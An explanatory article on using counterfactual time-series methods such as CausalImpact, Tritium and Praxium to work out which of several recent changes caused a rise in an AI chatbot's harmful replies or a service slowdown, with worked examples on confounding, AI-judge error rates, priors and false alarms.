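# Tracing a harmful AI update among several recent changes with counterfactual time-series estimation

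## The problem: one degradation, several recent changes

Counterfactual time-series estimation is a statistical method for measuring how an event affected a quantity tracked over time. An analyst forecasts how the quantity would have changed without the event, then compares the forecast with what happened. Engineers at large cloud services use the method to find which software installation slowed or broke a service. Companies that run AI products face a similar problem when a chatbot or coding assistant begins to give worse or more dangerous answers within days of several changes to it, and they have to work out which change was responsible.

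### The layers of an AI product

An AI assistant looks like one system to its users, but it has several parts, and the operator can change any of them separately. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces from a given input. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search or a customer database. Default settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. A router sends each request to one of several models. Serving software runs the model on racks of chips, and a fault in the software or chips can spoil the output even when the model itself is sound. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which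 examines Microsoft's incident records, gives the example of worn-out graphics processors that turn answers into gibberish. From here on, a "change" means an alteration to any of these parts.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain dated examples of most of them. On 10 January 2026 the company shortened the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model. On 22 January it rewrote the part of the system prompt that sets the personality of a related model, GPT-5.2 Instant, and on 10 February it updated GPT-5.2 Instant itself. On 18 March it changed the routing, making a smaller model the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of a larger one. Sometimes two layers change at once, as on 28 May, when an update to GPT-5.5 Instant also removed canvas, a tool for writing and coding.

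The January change also unintentionally cut the "Extended" setting, which users pick when they want longer reasoning. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. An investigator who listed possible causes by asking engineers what they meant to change would have missed this one.

In an invented example, a maker of kitchen appliances runs a support chatbot. On Monday the company edits the system prompt to ask for shorter replies. On Wednesday it adds a tool that searches repair manuals, and on Friday it moves to a newer version of the underlying model. Reviewers read 2,000 replies a day and mark the harmful ones, such as one that walks a customer through opening a microwave oven that is still plugged in. For months they have marked about 0.5% of replies as harmful, but by the following Monday the figure is 2.5%. The prompt edit, the tool and the model update are the candidate changes because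 each is recent enough to have caused the rise.

Real products change faster than this. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, between 26 and 28 October 2026 OpenAI introduced connections to iCloud mail and calendars, a way to exchange text messages with an AI agent, and a new model that altered the default presets for some users. The notes for 29 September alone have sixteen entries.

### Detection, attribution and explanation

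Detection means noticing that the harmful share has risen by more than ordinary day-to-day variation, and attribution means deciding which change caused the rise. Attribution can follow detection almost immediately. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitors had picked up more content flags. More often there is a longer gap, and generative AI seems to widen it. Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that one symptom could have several root causes. An unexpected model output, for example, might come from faulty hardware, a wrong configuration, a bug in the code or misuse by the customer. Detection was also weak, with people rather than automated monitors reporting 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other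 cloud services. This may be partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

Attribution also does not explain the mechanism. If the manual-search tool caused the degradation, the harmful share would have stayed near 0.5% had the company held the tool back, but that does not explain why the tool caused harm. The manuals may be written for trained technicians, so that the model passes on steps no customer should attempt, or the long extracts may cause the model to overlook the safety instructions in the prompt. Daily harm rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the company can switch the tool off without knowing which is true.

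The most urgent use of the answer is deciding what to switch off. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers who run large services, recommends restoring the service before looking for the root cause. For the appliance maker, that could mean immediately rolling back all three changes, or returning the system to the version that preceded them, which may well be right if customers are in danger. But the company then loses two harmless improvements along with the bad one, and it still doesn't know what to repair before it tries again. Restoring a service is also distinct from repairing the cause in Microsoft's records. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, while engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code.

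The company also owes its users a true account. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened its Claude models to save money or computing power. Anthropic denied that computing constraints were behind the changes, but at that point it acknowledged only a lower default level of reasoning. A week later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic named three separate changes. They had reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Until a company has traced a degradation to its causes, it can deny a rumour but can offer users little alternative explanation.

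### What it means for a change to be the cause

The appliance maker's daily share of harmful replies is its outcome series, the measurement over time that went wrong. To say that the tool caused the rise is to compare that series with a second one that nobody can observe: the values it would have taken had the company not added the tool and had everything else gone ahead as it did. This second series is the counterfactual. The effect of the tool on any given day is a subtraction:

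effect = observed value − counterfactual value

Each candidate change has its own counterfactual, in which that change is absent but the other two still happen. For the prompt edit, this is a week with the tool and the new model but without the edit. A forecast that uses only data from before Monday instead estimates a week with none of the three changes, so the gap between that forecast and the observed series is the combined effect of everything that happened from Monday on.

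The simplest estimate of the counterfactual is the share of harmful replies before the change. That share was 0.5% and is now 2.5%, a rise of two percentage points. Attributing the rise to the change is valid only if nothing else that affects the share changed at the same time. Suppose the company had also announced a safety recall that Thursday, and that a quarter of its customers normally ask about repairs. If 2% of replies to repair questions are harmful and replies to other questions never are, the overall share is 0.5%. If the recall then raises repair questions to half of all traffic, the share doubles to 1% even though the chatbot is the same. This is called confounding. Another influence on the outcome coincides with the change, so a before-and-after comparison attributes both effects to the change.

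The mix of questions does drift in practice. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that the prevalence of topics changed substantially over time, with a spread towards conversational and personal uses. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compared the topics people brought to two of OpenAI's models and found 52% less programming, 33% more health and 186% more roleplay with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5. If people would have turned to more personal topics anyway, the drift is a confounder and an analyst should remove it. But if they did so because the new model was more pleasant to talk to, removing the drift would hide part of the update's effect.

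A control series, which moves with the outcome series but is not affected by the change, helps account for outside influences. For example, the appliance maker might run a separate chatbot for its French customers, with its own prompt and tools and an older model that nobody changed that week. The recall also reaches French customers, so a rise in harmful replies there would show roughly how much the recall alone would have done. The number of calls to the company's telephone helpline would be a bad control, because customers call when the chatbot gives them poor answers, so the change affects the calls too. Google's CausalImpact software uses control series of this kind to forecast the counterfactual.

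Exposure, the share of requests that a change reaches at a given time, matters just as much. Operators rarely switch everyone over at once; Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that they apply a change to small fractions of traffic in stages. Suppose the manual-search tool is the cause and raises the harmful share from 0.5% to 2.5% among the requests it reaches. On Wednesday the company gives it to 10% of requests, so the overall share becomes 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2.5%, or 0.7%. In a sample of 2,000 replies, reviewers would then find about 14 harmful ones instead of the usual 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The next Monday the company extends the tool to all requests, and the reviewers find about 50. The damage becomes visible five days after the tool's first release and three days after the model update.

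### Blaming the latest change

An engineer who looked at that company's release log on Monday would probably suspect the model because it is the newest entry. Google calls this approach "What touched it last". Recent changes are a good place to start because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of reviews of outages from 2010 to 2017, new program versions triggered 37% of outages and new configurations another 31%. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that changes caused 54% of service failures at the Chinese internet company Baidu.

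Toolmakers have built the habit of suspecting recent changes into software. Grafana Labs' *Sift analysis*, a diagnostic feature for cloud systems, marks a result as "interesting" if any rollout occurred during the period under investigation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) instructs its AI investigator to give top priority to changes made within minutes before an alert, calling them "prime root cause suspects".

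The percentages from Google and Baidu show that a change is often the cause of a problem, but they are no reason to blame the most recent one, and a large operator always has several recent changes. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors software rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one a day. When monitors kept flagging harmless rollouts, engineers wasted time on false alarms and would come to distrust the monitors.

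The responsible change is harder to identify when the harm appears late. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of the rollout, and for those the newest change is a reasonable guess. But Li and colleagues also describe a fault that appeared more than 32 hours after deployment, because only particular customer workloads triggered it. At 300 rollouts a day, about 400 others would have started somewhere in Azure in that time.

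Sometimes none of the operator's changes caused the degradation. Azure's customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, so failed requests rise on Monday regardless of what engineers installed over the weekend. In another Azure case, faults appeared both before and after an operating system update on more than 200 clusters, and defective firmware had caused them all. Google describes an application whose response time rose nearly tenfold on a Saturday, when no installation was under way. The most recent installations, which an engineer might still have blamed, had finished days earlier, and other applications on the same infrastructure ran normally.

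### "Harmful" and "slow"

Most of these cloud cases concern crashes, failed requests and delays, which machines can record without anyone having to judge them. But when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the request succeeds and the server logs no error, so a person or another program has to read the reply and judge whether it is harmful.

Even expert judges disagree about whether a reply is desirable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the model's replies in serious mental health situations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and cautioned that at such low levels, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

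Because nobody can read millions of conversations, operators often give the job to a second AI model. Its errors then enter the outcome series. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes them with two numbers that doctors use for medical tests. Applied to the appliance maker, sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly lets pass. The share it reports is

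measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose the appliance maker's AI judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of replies are actually harmful, the judge flags about 1.4% of all replies, and roughly two thirds of those flags are mistakes. Then the model update makes replies blunter, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The reported share of harmful replies rises to 2.4%. On the company's graph, this looks much like a serious safety failure on the day of the update, even though customers receive no more harmful replies than before.

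An operator can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies and using the labels to estimate the judge's error rates. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction which suits one model may not suit another, so comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one. An attribution that involves a model update depends on such a comparison, so the company would need fresh labels for the new version before it could trust the jump. The judge is also software that its owner updates. OpenAI says that future measurements from its own tools may not be directly comparable with past ones. If the appliance maker had improved its judge that same Friday, the measured harm rate could have changed with no change in the replies.

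## How CausalImpact estimates what would have happened

Google engineers developed CausalImpact to measure the effect of advertising, such as how many extra website visits a campaign brings. The post announcing its public release in September 2014, Google's *CausalImpact*, describes the difficulty of estimating such effects without a randomised experiment. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) sets out the statistics. The method forecasts the counterfactual from the outcome series' own history, a set of control series and prior assumptions about how such series behave. It is Bayesian, meaning that the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow that range.

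### The equations

Suppose the true rate of harmful replies at the appliance maker stays at exactly 0.5% for months. Reviewers who read 2,000 replies a day will find 10 harmful ones on average, but on most days chance alone will put the number anywhere from about 4 to 16. A forecast has to separate this noise from real movements in the rate. Brodersen and colleagues do it with a pair of equations:

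yₜ = Zₜᵀαₜ + εₜ  (observation equation)

αₜ₊₁ = Tₜαₜ + Rₜηₜ  (state equation)

Here yₜ is the measurement on day t, such as the share of replies that reviewers marked as harmful. The state, αₜ, is a list of quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the underlying rate and the speed at which it is rising. Zₜ is a list of weights, and Zₜᵀαₜ is the sum of those quantities, each multiplied by its weight. The last term, εₜ, is measurement noise with mean zero and variance σₜ².

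The state equation describes how the hidden quantities change from one day to the next. Tₜ is a matrix, or table of numbers, that converts today's state into tomorrow's expected state. ηₜ is a list of random shocks with mean zero and variances given by the matrix Qₜ. Rₜ determines which parts of the state the shocks affect.

An analyst fills in this framework with components. One is the local linear trend, which has a level μₜ and a slope δₜ:

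μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + uₜ

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + vₜ

If the level is 0.50% today and the slope is 0.01 percentage points a day, the expected level tomorrow is 0.51%. The random shocks uₜ and vₜ let both the level and the slope drift. This trend adapts quickly to recent movements, which helps over a few days, but over longer periods it can produce implausibly wide ranges. Brodersen and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the slope returns towards a long-run value D:

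δₜ₊₁ = D + ρ(δₜ − D) + vₜ

ρ lies between −1 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, half of any gap between the slope and D remains after one day, apart from new shocks. CausalImpact's default model is simpler than either version because, in Brodersen's source code, it includes a level that drifts but no slope.

The seasonal component handles regular cycles, such as Azure's rise in failed requests every Monday. For daily data with a weekly cycle it is

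γₜ₊₁ = −(γₜ + γₜ₋₁ + … + γₜ₋₅) + wₜ

where γₜ is the amount that the day of the week adds to the measurement or takes from it, and wₜ is another random shock. The seven effects in a week sum to zero on average. If the last six add up to −0.12 percentage points, the expected effect tomorrow is +0.12. CausalImpact leaves this component out unless the user asks for it, so an analyst who forgets the setting may mistake an ordinary Monday for the effect of a weekend change.

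Control series enter through a regression. With k controls, the full model becomes

yₜ = μₜ + γₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + βₖxₖₜ + εₜ

where xⱼₜ is the value of control j on day t, and the coefficient βⱼ is the amount by which the outcome tends to move when that control moves by one unit. If the appliance maker's French chatbot has a coefficient of 1, a rise of 0.3 points in its harmful share raises the forecast for the main chatbot by 0.3 points. The controls are valuable mainly because their data continue after the change, so the forecast can reflect surprises such as the recall.

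The model matches each day's outcome with the same day's controls. If French customers always react two days later, the analyst has to know that and shift the series by two days, because the software does not search for delays.

### Selecting the controls

The appliance maker might have 30 possible controls, including chatbots in other countries and counts of web searches about ovens. With a few weeks of data, an ordinary regression on all 30 could fit the past almost perfectly by coincidence and then forecast badly. Brodersen and colleagues guard against this with a spike-and-slab prior. The "spike" is the probability that a control's coefficient is exactly zero, meaning that the control is left out of the model. The "slab" is a wide bell curve, usually centred on zero, for the coefficients of the remaining controls.

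By default, CausalImpact sets the expected number of useful controls to three, so each of the 30 starts with a 3/30, or 10%, chance of inclusion. The prior probability of a particular set is found by multiplying 0.1 for each control in the set and 0.9 for each one left out. For the French chatbot alone, it is 0.1 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.5%. The data then update these probabilities. If the French series tracked the main one closely before the change, most of the plausible models will include it. The software averages over the models instead of choosing one, so uncertainty about which controls matter widens the range of the forecast.

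The default prior also assumes that the controls explain 80% of the variation in the outcome, and gives this guess the weight of 50 observations. An operator with 30 days of data since its last major update has fewer observations than that, so the guess could considerably affect the forecast.

### Simulating the missing series

Before fitting the model, CausalImpact blanks out the outcome series from the change onwards but keeps the controls for the whole period. It then runs a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two steps. It first uses the current guesses for the coefficients and variances to simulate a possible history of the hidden level and cycles that fits the data. It then simulates new coefficients and variances that fit that history. After many rounds, the simulated values occur in proportion to how plausible they are, given the data and the prior.

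From each round the software simulates one complete counterfactual, ỹₜ, for every day of the post-period. By default it runs 1,000 rounds. If n is the last day of the pre-period, each simulated counterfactual gives

pointwise effect on day t: φₜ = yₜ − ỹₜ

cumulative effect up to day t: φₙ₊₁ + φₙ₊₂ + … + φₜ

average effect up to day t: (φₙ₊₁ + φₙ₊₂ + … + φₜ) / (t − n)

Suppose reviewers find 50, 48 and 52 harmful replies on the three days after a change, and one simulated counterfactual has 11, 9 and 10. The pointwise effects are the daily differences, 39, 39 and 42. They add up to a cumulative effect of 120 replies, an average of 40 a day. Other simulations give slightly different estimates. The middle 95% of these estimates form the 95% credible interval, which contains the true effect with 95% probability if the model is right.

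Each simulation needs to cover the whole period. If the hidden level drifts upwards early in a simulation, it tends to stay high, so the forecast errors on neighbouring days add up instead of cancelling. Treating the days as independent would therefore make the interval for the total too narrow.

The cumulative effect makes sense for counts of events, such as harmful replies, but not for a daily percentage, since an increase of two percentage points on each of seven days is not a 14-point increase. The average effect works for both, but it depends on how many days the analyst includes. If a faulty update causes harm for only three days, the average shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds later days.

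### What the tail probability means

*An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, CausalImpact's user guide, works through an artificial example with a known effect. The series has 100 time points and one control, and the guide's code adds 10 to the outcome from point 71 onwards. The software estimates an effect of 10.5 per point, with an interval from 9.8 to 11, and a cumulative effect of 315 over the 30 points. It also prints a "posterior tail-area probability" of 0.00101 and a "posterior probability of an effect" of 99.8993%.

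The source code of tscausal, a related package that partly follows CausalImpact, contains the calculation behind such figures. The program adds up each simulated counterfactual over the post-period and counts the totals at least as extreme as the observed one, on whichever side has fewer. Then

p = (number of such totals + 1) / (number of simulations + 1)

The guide's p of 0.00101 matches 1/993, the smallest value this formula can give with 992 simulations, so none of the simulated totals reached the observed one. With ten times as many simulations, p would have been about a tenth as large on the same data.

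A small p means the forecasting model would rarely produce such a total if the series had carried on as before. The "probability of an effect" is 1 − p. It is not the probability that the change under investigation was responsible, because the calculation uses no information about what else happened that day. If the appliance maker had installed a new model and a new tool on the same Friday, an analyst investigating either one would get the same p.

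The CausalImpact function manual also warns that p is one-sided, while checking whether the interval contains zero is a two-sided test. Because CausalImpact calculates p from whichever tail is smaller, an analyst who declares an effect whenever p is below 0.05 would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time, even with a perfect forecasting model. Declaring an effect only when the 95% interval excludes zero would lower that rate to 5%.

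### Tests on simulated and real data

Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on simulated daily series from January 2013 to June 2014, with a simulated campaign starting on 1 January 2014. Each series depended on two controls whose coefficients drifted slowly. They multiplied the outcome during the campaign by a known factor, ranging from no change to a doubling, and ran 256 simulations for each effect size. The method missed lifts of 1% or less in about 90% of cases but detected a 25% lift in most. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

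In another set of simulations, with the lift fixed at 10%, the estimates' errors grew as the campaign went on, because the hidden level takes random steps that accumulate. If the harmful share drifts by a typical 0.02 percentage points a day, the uncertainty from drift alone grows with the square root of time, to 0.1 points after 25 days and 0.2 after 100. In one of the paper's illustrations, a real effect fades. About five months after the start, the interval for its cumulative effect widens enough to include zero, and an analyst would no longer declare an effect. This is a reason for an operator to look at the days just after a change before the months that follow.

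These results hold only while the structure of the data stays the same. The estimates became considerably less reliable when the researchers tripled the size of the coefficients' random steps 90 days into the campaign.

*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* tests CausalImpact on a real advertising campaign that ran for six weeks in 95 of 190 US market regions. The experimenters had ranked the regions by sales, grouped them in pairs and assigned the pairs at random, so a conventional comparison could serve as a benchmark. That comparison estimated 84,700 extra clicks, with an interval of 19% to 22%. CausalImpact, using the untreated regions as controls, estimated 88,400 clicks, or 22%, with an interval of 13% to 30%. When the researchers replaced those controls with Google searches related to the advertiser's industry, the estimate was 85,900 clicks, or 21%,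 with an interval of 12% to 30%. Finally, they tested the regions without the campaign and found a rise of 2%, with an interval of −6% to 10%, which is consistent with no effect.

They concluded that the method had "effectively obviated the need for the original randomised experiment". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single campaign with a large effect. With intervals this wide, the method could not have distinguished a 5% effect from none. Two weeks before the campaign, clicks jumped in both treated and untreated regions, and the industry searches did not predict the jump. If it had come two weeks into the campaign, the analysis with industry searches would have counted it as an effect of the ads, while the comparison between regions would have removed it.

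### Two assumptions about the controls

The method depends on the change having no effect on the control series. Suppose the outcome and a control both stand at 100 before a change, and the control's coefficient is 1. The change raises the outcome by 10, to 110, but it also raises the control by 6, to 106. The software then forecasts that the outcome would have reached 106 without the change, and its estimate of the effect is 110 − 106 = 4. More than half of the damage has disappeared. In general, with one control,

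estimated effect ≈ true effect − coefficient × effect on the control

If the change had instead lowered the control by 6, the estimate would have been 16. If it had raised the control by 6 without affecting the outcome, the software would have reported an improvement of 6 when there was none.

The spike-and-slab prior does not prevent this, because it selects controls by how well they predicted the outcome before the change, and a control that the change later affects may have predicted it very well. There is some reason to expect this, since metrics for two chatbots that share a model and serving software will tend to move together, and a change to the shared parts will affect both. So the analyst has to argue from knowledge of the system that a control is unaffected. *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions* deals with a similar problem in supermarkets, where a price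 cut on one product can take sales from a competing one.

*Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* (2020) treats the sales of two competing products as a pair of outcomes in its simulations, instead of using one as a control for the other.

The method also requires the relation between controls and outcome to stay the same after the change. Suppose the French chatbot's harmful share has always moved one for one with the main chatbot's, but the recalled oven sold only half as well in France. The recall raises the main chatbot's harmful share from 0.5% to 1%, and the French one only from 0.5% to 0.75%. The software then forecasts 0.75% for the main chatbot and attributes the remaining 0.25 percentage points to whichever change the analyst is testing. CausalImpact has an option that lets the coefficients drift over time, but the software blanks out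 the outcome after the change, so it has no data to estimate the new relation. The option mostly makes the forecast less certain and, according to the user guide, often makes the model too flexible.

### Forecasting without controls

Many operators will have no control that meets both conditions. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (2017), a guide to the package that CausalImpact uses to fit its models, describes a series' own past values and other series measured at the same time as two sources of information about it. Without controls, CausalImpact still runs, but it has only the past values, so it drops the regression and forecasts from the level and any seasonal cycle the user has requested. If the user has not requested a cycle, the central forecast is a flat line.

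A flat forecast cannot account for a recall, and it can also go wrong when nothing unusual happens. Suppose the harmful share has been climbing by 0.01 points a day for 60 days, from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the model lets the level move very little, its forecast may lie near the average of 0.5%. If the climb continues, the share averages about 0.85% over the next ten days, and a harmless change appears to have added 0.35 points. *Improving CausalImpact with a bsts custom forecast* describes the opposite error, a missed effect, in a series that had been falling until an intervention reversed the decline. The default forecast stayed near the old average, so the software found no convincing effect. A custom forecast gave better results.

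Controls also help in related methods. *Are We in Control?* compared several ways of analysing a series before and after an event. When the treated series and the control had different noise, intervals from models without a control contained the true effect less often than intervals from the other designs.

### One date and one change

Brodersen's source code accepts exactly one pre-period and one post-period, and the user has to supply the dates. These dates determine which measurements the software uses to fit the model and which it compares with the forecast. Nothing in the equations represents the change, so only their timing distinguishes a prompt edit from a model update.

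Suppose the appliance maker's model update was the sole cause, and the harmful share jumped from 0.5% to 2.5% on Friday and stayed there through the following Monday. An analyst who enters Friday as the date gets an average effect of 2 percentage points over four days. Entering Wednesday, when the tool arrived, adds two days without harm from the update and lowers the average to about 1.3 points over six days. Entering the earlier Monday, the date of the prompt edit, gives an average of 1 point over eight days. All three analyses would probably show a clear effect, even though two of the changes had none, so choosing among the dates requires a further procedure.

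*Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (Waken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement explicitly for a related method it introduces, which assumes that the analyst knows the exact date and that no other shock affects the series afterwards. Even the date of a single change can be a matter of judgement. *Long-term impact of the expansion of a hospital liaison psychiatry service* evaluated an expansion that took effect in September 2014, but set the date at July because the hospital's preparations, such as recruiting nurses, might already have had an effect. Other methods estimate the date from the data, as *Bayesian Model Averaging with Change Points to Assess the Impact of Vaccination* does for vaccination programmes. An estimated date could help an operator narrow down the candidates, but it would not separate two changes made on the same day.

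### False alarms

Waken and colleagues also checked how often CausalImpact finds effects that do not exist. They simulated 300 datasets with no effect, each with 40 time points before the supposed event and 20 after, and gave the software no control series. With its default settings, CausalImpact reported an overall effect in 73% of the datasets, whereas a correct 95% interval would give a false positive in 5%.

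The likely cause is a setting for how far the hidden level moves from one time point to the next. The default guess is one hundredth of the series' standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and the software gives that guess the weight of 32 observations. In the simulated data the level moved much more than this, so the software reported ordinary drift as an effect. When Waken and colleagues estimated the setting from each series' history, false alarms fell to 20%. Their own model produced false alarms in 2.3% of datasets.

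Waken and colleagues' simulation was a hard test, and it suited their model, which has the same kind of drift built in. In the overall series, each random step in the level was nearly as large as the measurement noise. The CausalImpact guide recommends the default value only for stable series whose controls explain most of the variation, and suggests a value ten times larger when in doubt. But an operator who runs the software with its default settings and without good controls faces much the same conditions as the simulation, and should not put much trust in a small p-value.

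To check for this problem on their own data, analysts can follow the guide's suggestion and run the software on an imaginary change at a past date, where it should find no effect. Brodersen and colleagues propose the same test for learning how large an effect must be to be detectable. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) applied such a test to a related method, using UK unemployment figures and a randomly chosen date before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the estimated effect stayed around zero. Passing one such test is weak evidence, though, because a method that raises false alarms 20% of the time would still pass 80% of the time.

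CausalPy's *Placebo-in-time and falsification* repeats the test on several past dates when nothing happened and compares the real effect with the spread of false ones. A jump of two percentage points after a model update counts as evidence only if it is clearly larger than the jumps the method finds on those dates. The false-positive rate can be high. In an example from *Placebo Bayesian quasi experiments*, a design with a 90.1% chance of detecting effects of the expected size also had a false-positive rate of 40.8%. The check needs past periods in which nobody changed anything important, and a company that alters its chatbot every few days may have few.

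## Choosing among several installations: Tritium and Praxium

CausalImpact tests one date at a time, so an engineer with five recent installations gets five sets of results and still has to choose among them. Two research systems, both with authors at Boston University, use CausalImpact to help with that choice. *Tritium* (Allen, Toslali and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a particular update caused a slowdown, and *Praxium* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2026) picks one installation from a list.

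Both systems are for applications made of microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. A railway's booking site might have one service that plans journeys and another that looks up stations, each updated separately by its own team. If the station service becomes slow, so does the journey planner, which waits for its answers. Because the planner depends on the station service, engineers call the planner "upstream" and the station service "downstream".

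### Tritium's test of a single update

Tritium begins its analysis when a service has received a new version and a performance measure has changed significantly. In the experiments, this measure was latency, the time a service takes to respond. Tritium identifies which services call one another by using traces, which record each request's path through the application. It also checks which services share a machine, since a program that uses too much memory can slow others on the same machine. It excludes any update to a service that has neither kind of connection to the slow one.

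For the remaining updates, Tritium uses data from before the slowdown to find the metrics that moved most closely with the slow service's latency. CausalImpact forecasts the latency from these metrics, at first excluding any from the updated service. If the forecast matches what happened, Tritium rules out the update and attributes the slowdown to something else. If it doesn't match, Tritium adds the updated service's telemetry, such as its latency, error rate and memory use, and runs the forecast again. If the new forecast is much better, Tritium attributes the slowdown to the update.

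Suppose the journey planner normally takes 200 milliseconds to respond, including 50 spent waiting for the station service. A faulty update makes the station service 100 milliseconds slower, so the planner now takes 300. A forecast without the station service's telemetry stays at 200 and leaves 100 milliseconds unexplained. In the past, each extra millisecond at the station service has added one to the planner's response time, so a forecast that includes the station service's latency rises to 300 and matches the observed time.

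Analysts normally use CausalImpact with control series that the change does not affect. Tritium instead deliberately adds a series that the update may have affected. If the effect then disappears, Tritium treats this as evidence that the update caused the damage. The estimate of the damage is still the 100 milliseconds from the first forecast.

Allen and colleagues ran two 20-minute experiments on Train Ticket, a benchmark application with 41 microservices that imitates a railway booking site. Halfway through each, they installed a new version of the station service with a deliberate delay of 100 milliseconds, then tried to explain the latency of the upstream travel service. They kept 14 of the hundreds of metrics, all with a correlation above 0.6 with that latency.

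In the first experiment, ten simulated workers sent requests at a constant load. Without the station service's telemetry, CausalImpact gave a 100% probability that an outside event had affected the travel service. Adding the telemetry lowered the probability to 50.65%. This is about the lowest possible result, even for a perfect forecast, because the probability is calculated as 1 − p, and p comes from the smaller tail, so it can't be much above 50%.

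In the second experiment, up to three extra workers joined in four short bursts. The probability fell from 93.41% to 74.53%, a much less convincing result. The first forecast was below 95%, which Allen and colleagues mention as the usual threshold for saying that an outside event has affected a service. An engineer who applied that threshold strictly would have stopped there and cleared a faulty update. The paper relies on the drop between the two forecasts instead, but sets no rule for how large the drop has to be. Both experiments also used a faulty update, so they don't show how often Tritium would wrongly implicate a harmless one.

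### How a surge in traffic can look like a faulty update

Suppose the new station service is as fast as the old one, but a ticket sale begins just after its installation and the number of requests doubles. The journey planner passes the extra requests to the station service, where they queue. The station service's latency rises from 50 to 150 milliseconds and the planner's from 200 to 300. These are the same figures as for the faulty update, and adding the station service's latency would improve the forecast just as much.

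*Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the causal links that make this possible. More traffic at a service can increase its resource use, latency and errors. It also sends more traffic to downstream services, whose latency adds to that of the service that called them. The station service's latency therefore predicts the planner's latency well, whether the original cause is a bad update or a crowd of customers.

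Tritium has some protection against this error, because its first forecast can include request volume, which was one of the well-correlated metrics in the experiments. If request volume predicts the whole slowdown, Tritium clears the update without going on to the station service. But CausalImpact's regression assumes that latency rises in proportion to traffic, and near full capacity it rises much faster. In a simple queueing model,

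average response time = processing time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the time that the service is busy. With a processing time of 25 milliseconds, the response time is about 42 milliseconds at 40% utilisation, 50 at 50% and 125 at 80%. A straight line through the first two points predicts only 75 milliseconds at 80%. The other 50 would look like the work of something besides traffic, and the station service's latency would account for them.

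The experiment with varying load did not test this problem. The largest burst after the installation had three extra workers, and so did one of the bursts before it, so the model had already been fitted to latency under a load of that size.

A better test is whether the station service is slower than its traffic would predict. It would not be during the ticket sale, but it would be after the faulty update. CIRCA, the method in the 2022 paper, applies this principle by treating a metric as a root cause only if it departs from what its direct causes predict. On a set of real failures, CIRCA's first guess was right more often than that of any competing method. However, it has to learn normal behaviour from healthy periods. In one database failure shown in the paper, a metric that helps to predict the load rose above 1,000, far beyond its values before the failure, so there were no healthy data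 at that level for comparison. A sale that brings record traffic would cause the same problem.

Tritium's test also requires each update to have its own telemetry. In the appliance maker's example, the manual-search tool would qualify, because the company can record how often the chatbot calls it. But a safety recall would increase both the calls to the tool and the share of harmful replies, even if the tool were harmless, which is the same problem as in the ticket sale example. The edit to the system prompt is text that applies to every conversation, so it has no latency, error rate or memory use that an analyst could add to the forecast.

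When there are several updates, Tritium may implicate more than one. Suppose the station service and a database it depends on were both updated, and the database is at fault. The database slows the station service, which slows the planner, so telemetry from either the database or the station service would improve the forecast. Allen and colleagues propose automatic rollback to check the result, but an engineer would still have to choose which update to roll back first.

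### How Praxium picks one installation

Praxium works with software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their services. A new version of a service may add several packages, and a fault in any of them can slow the service. A companion tool, PraxiPaaS, identifies newly installed packages from the files that have changed, and Praxium records them with the time of each installation.

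Praxium detects problems with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress measurements and then reconstruct them. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 18 hours of data from a healthy application, so it reconstructs normal behaviour well and unusual behaviour badly, and a large reconstruction error suggests a problem. They recommend checking ten-minute windows of data, each starting five minutes after the last, and raising an alarm only when two consecutive windows look abnormal. In tests with an overloaded processor, 97.2% of the windows that the network flagged were truly abnormal. Requiring two in a row raised this to 100% but delayed the alarm by five minutes.

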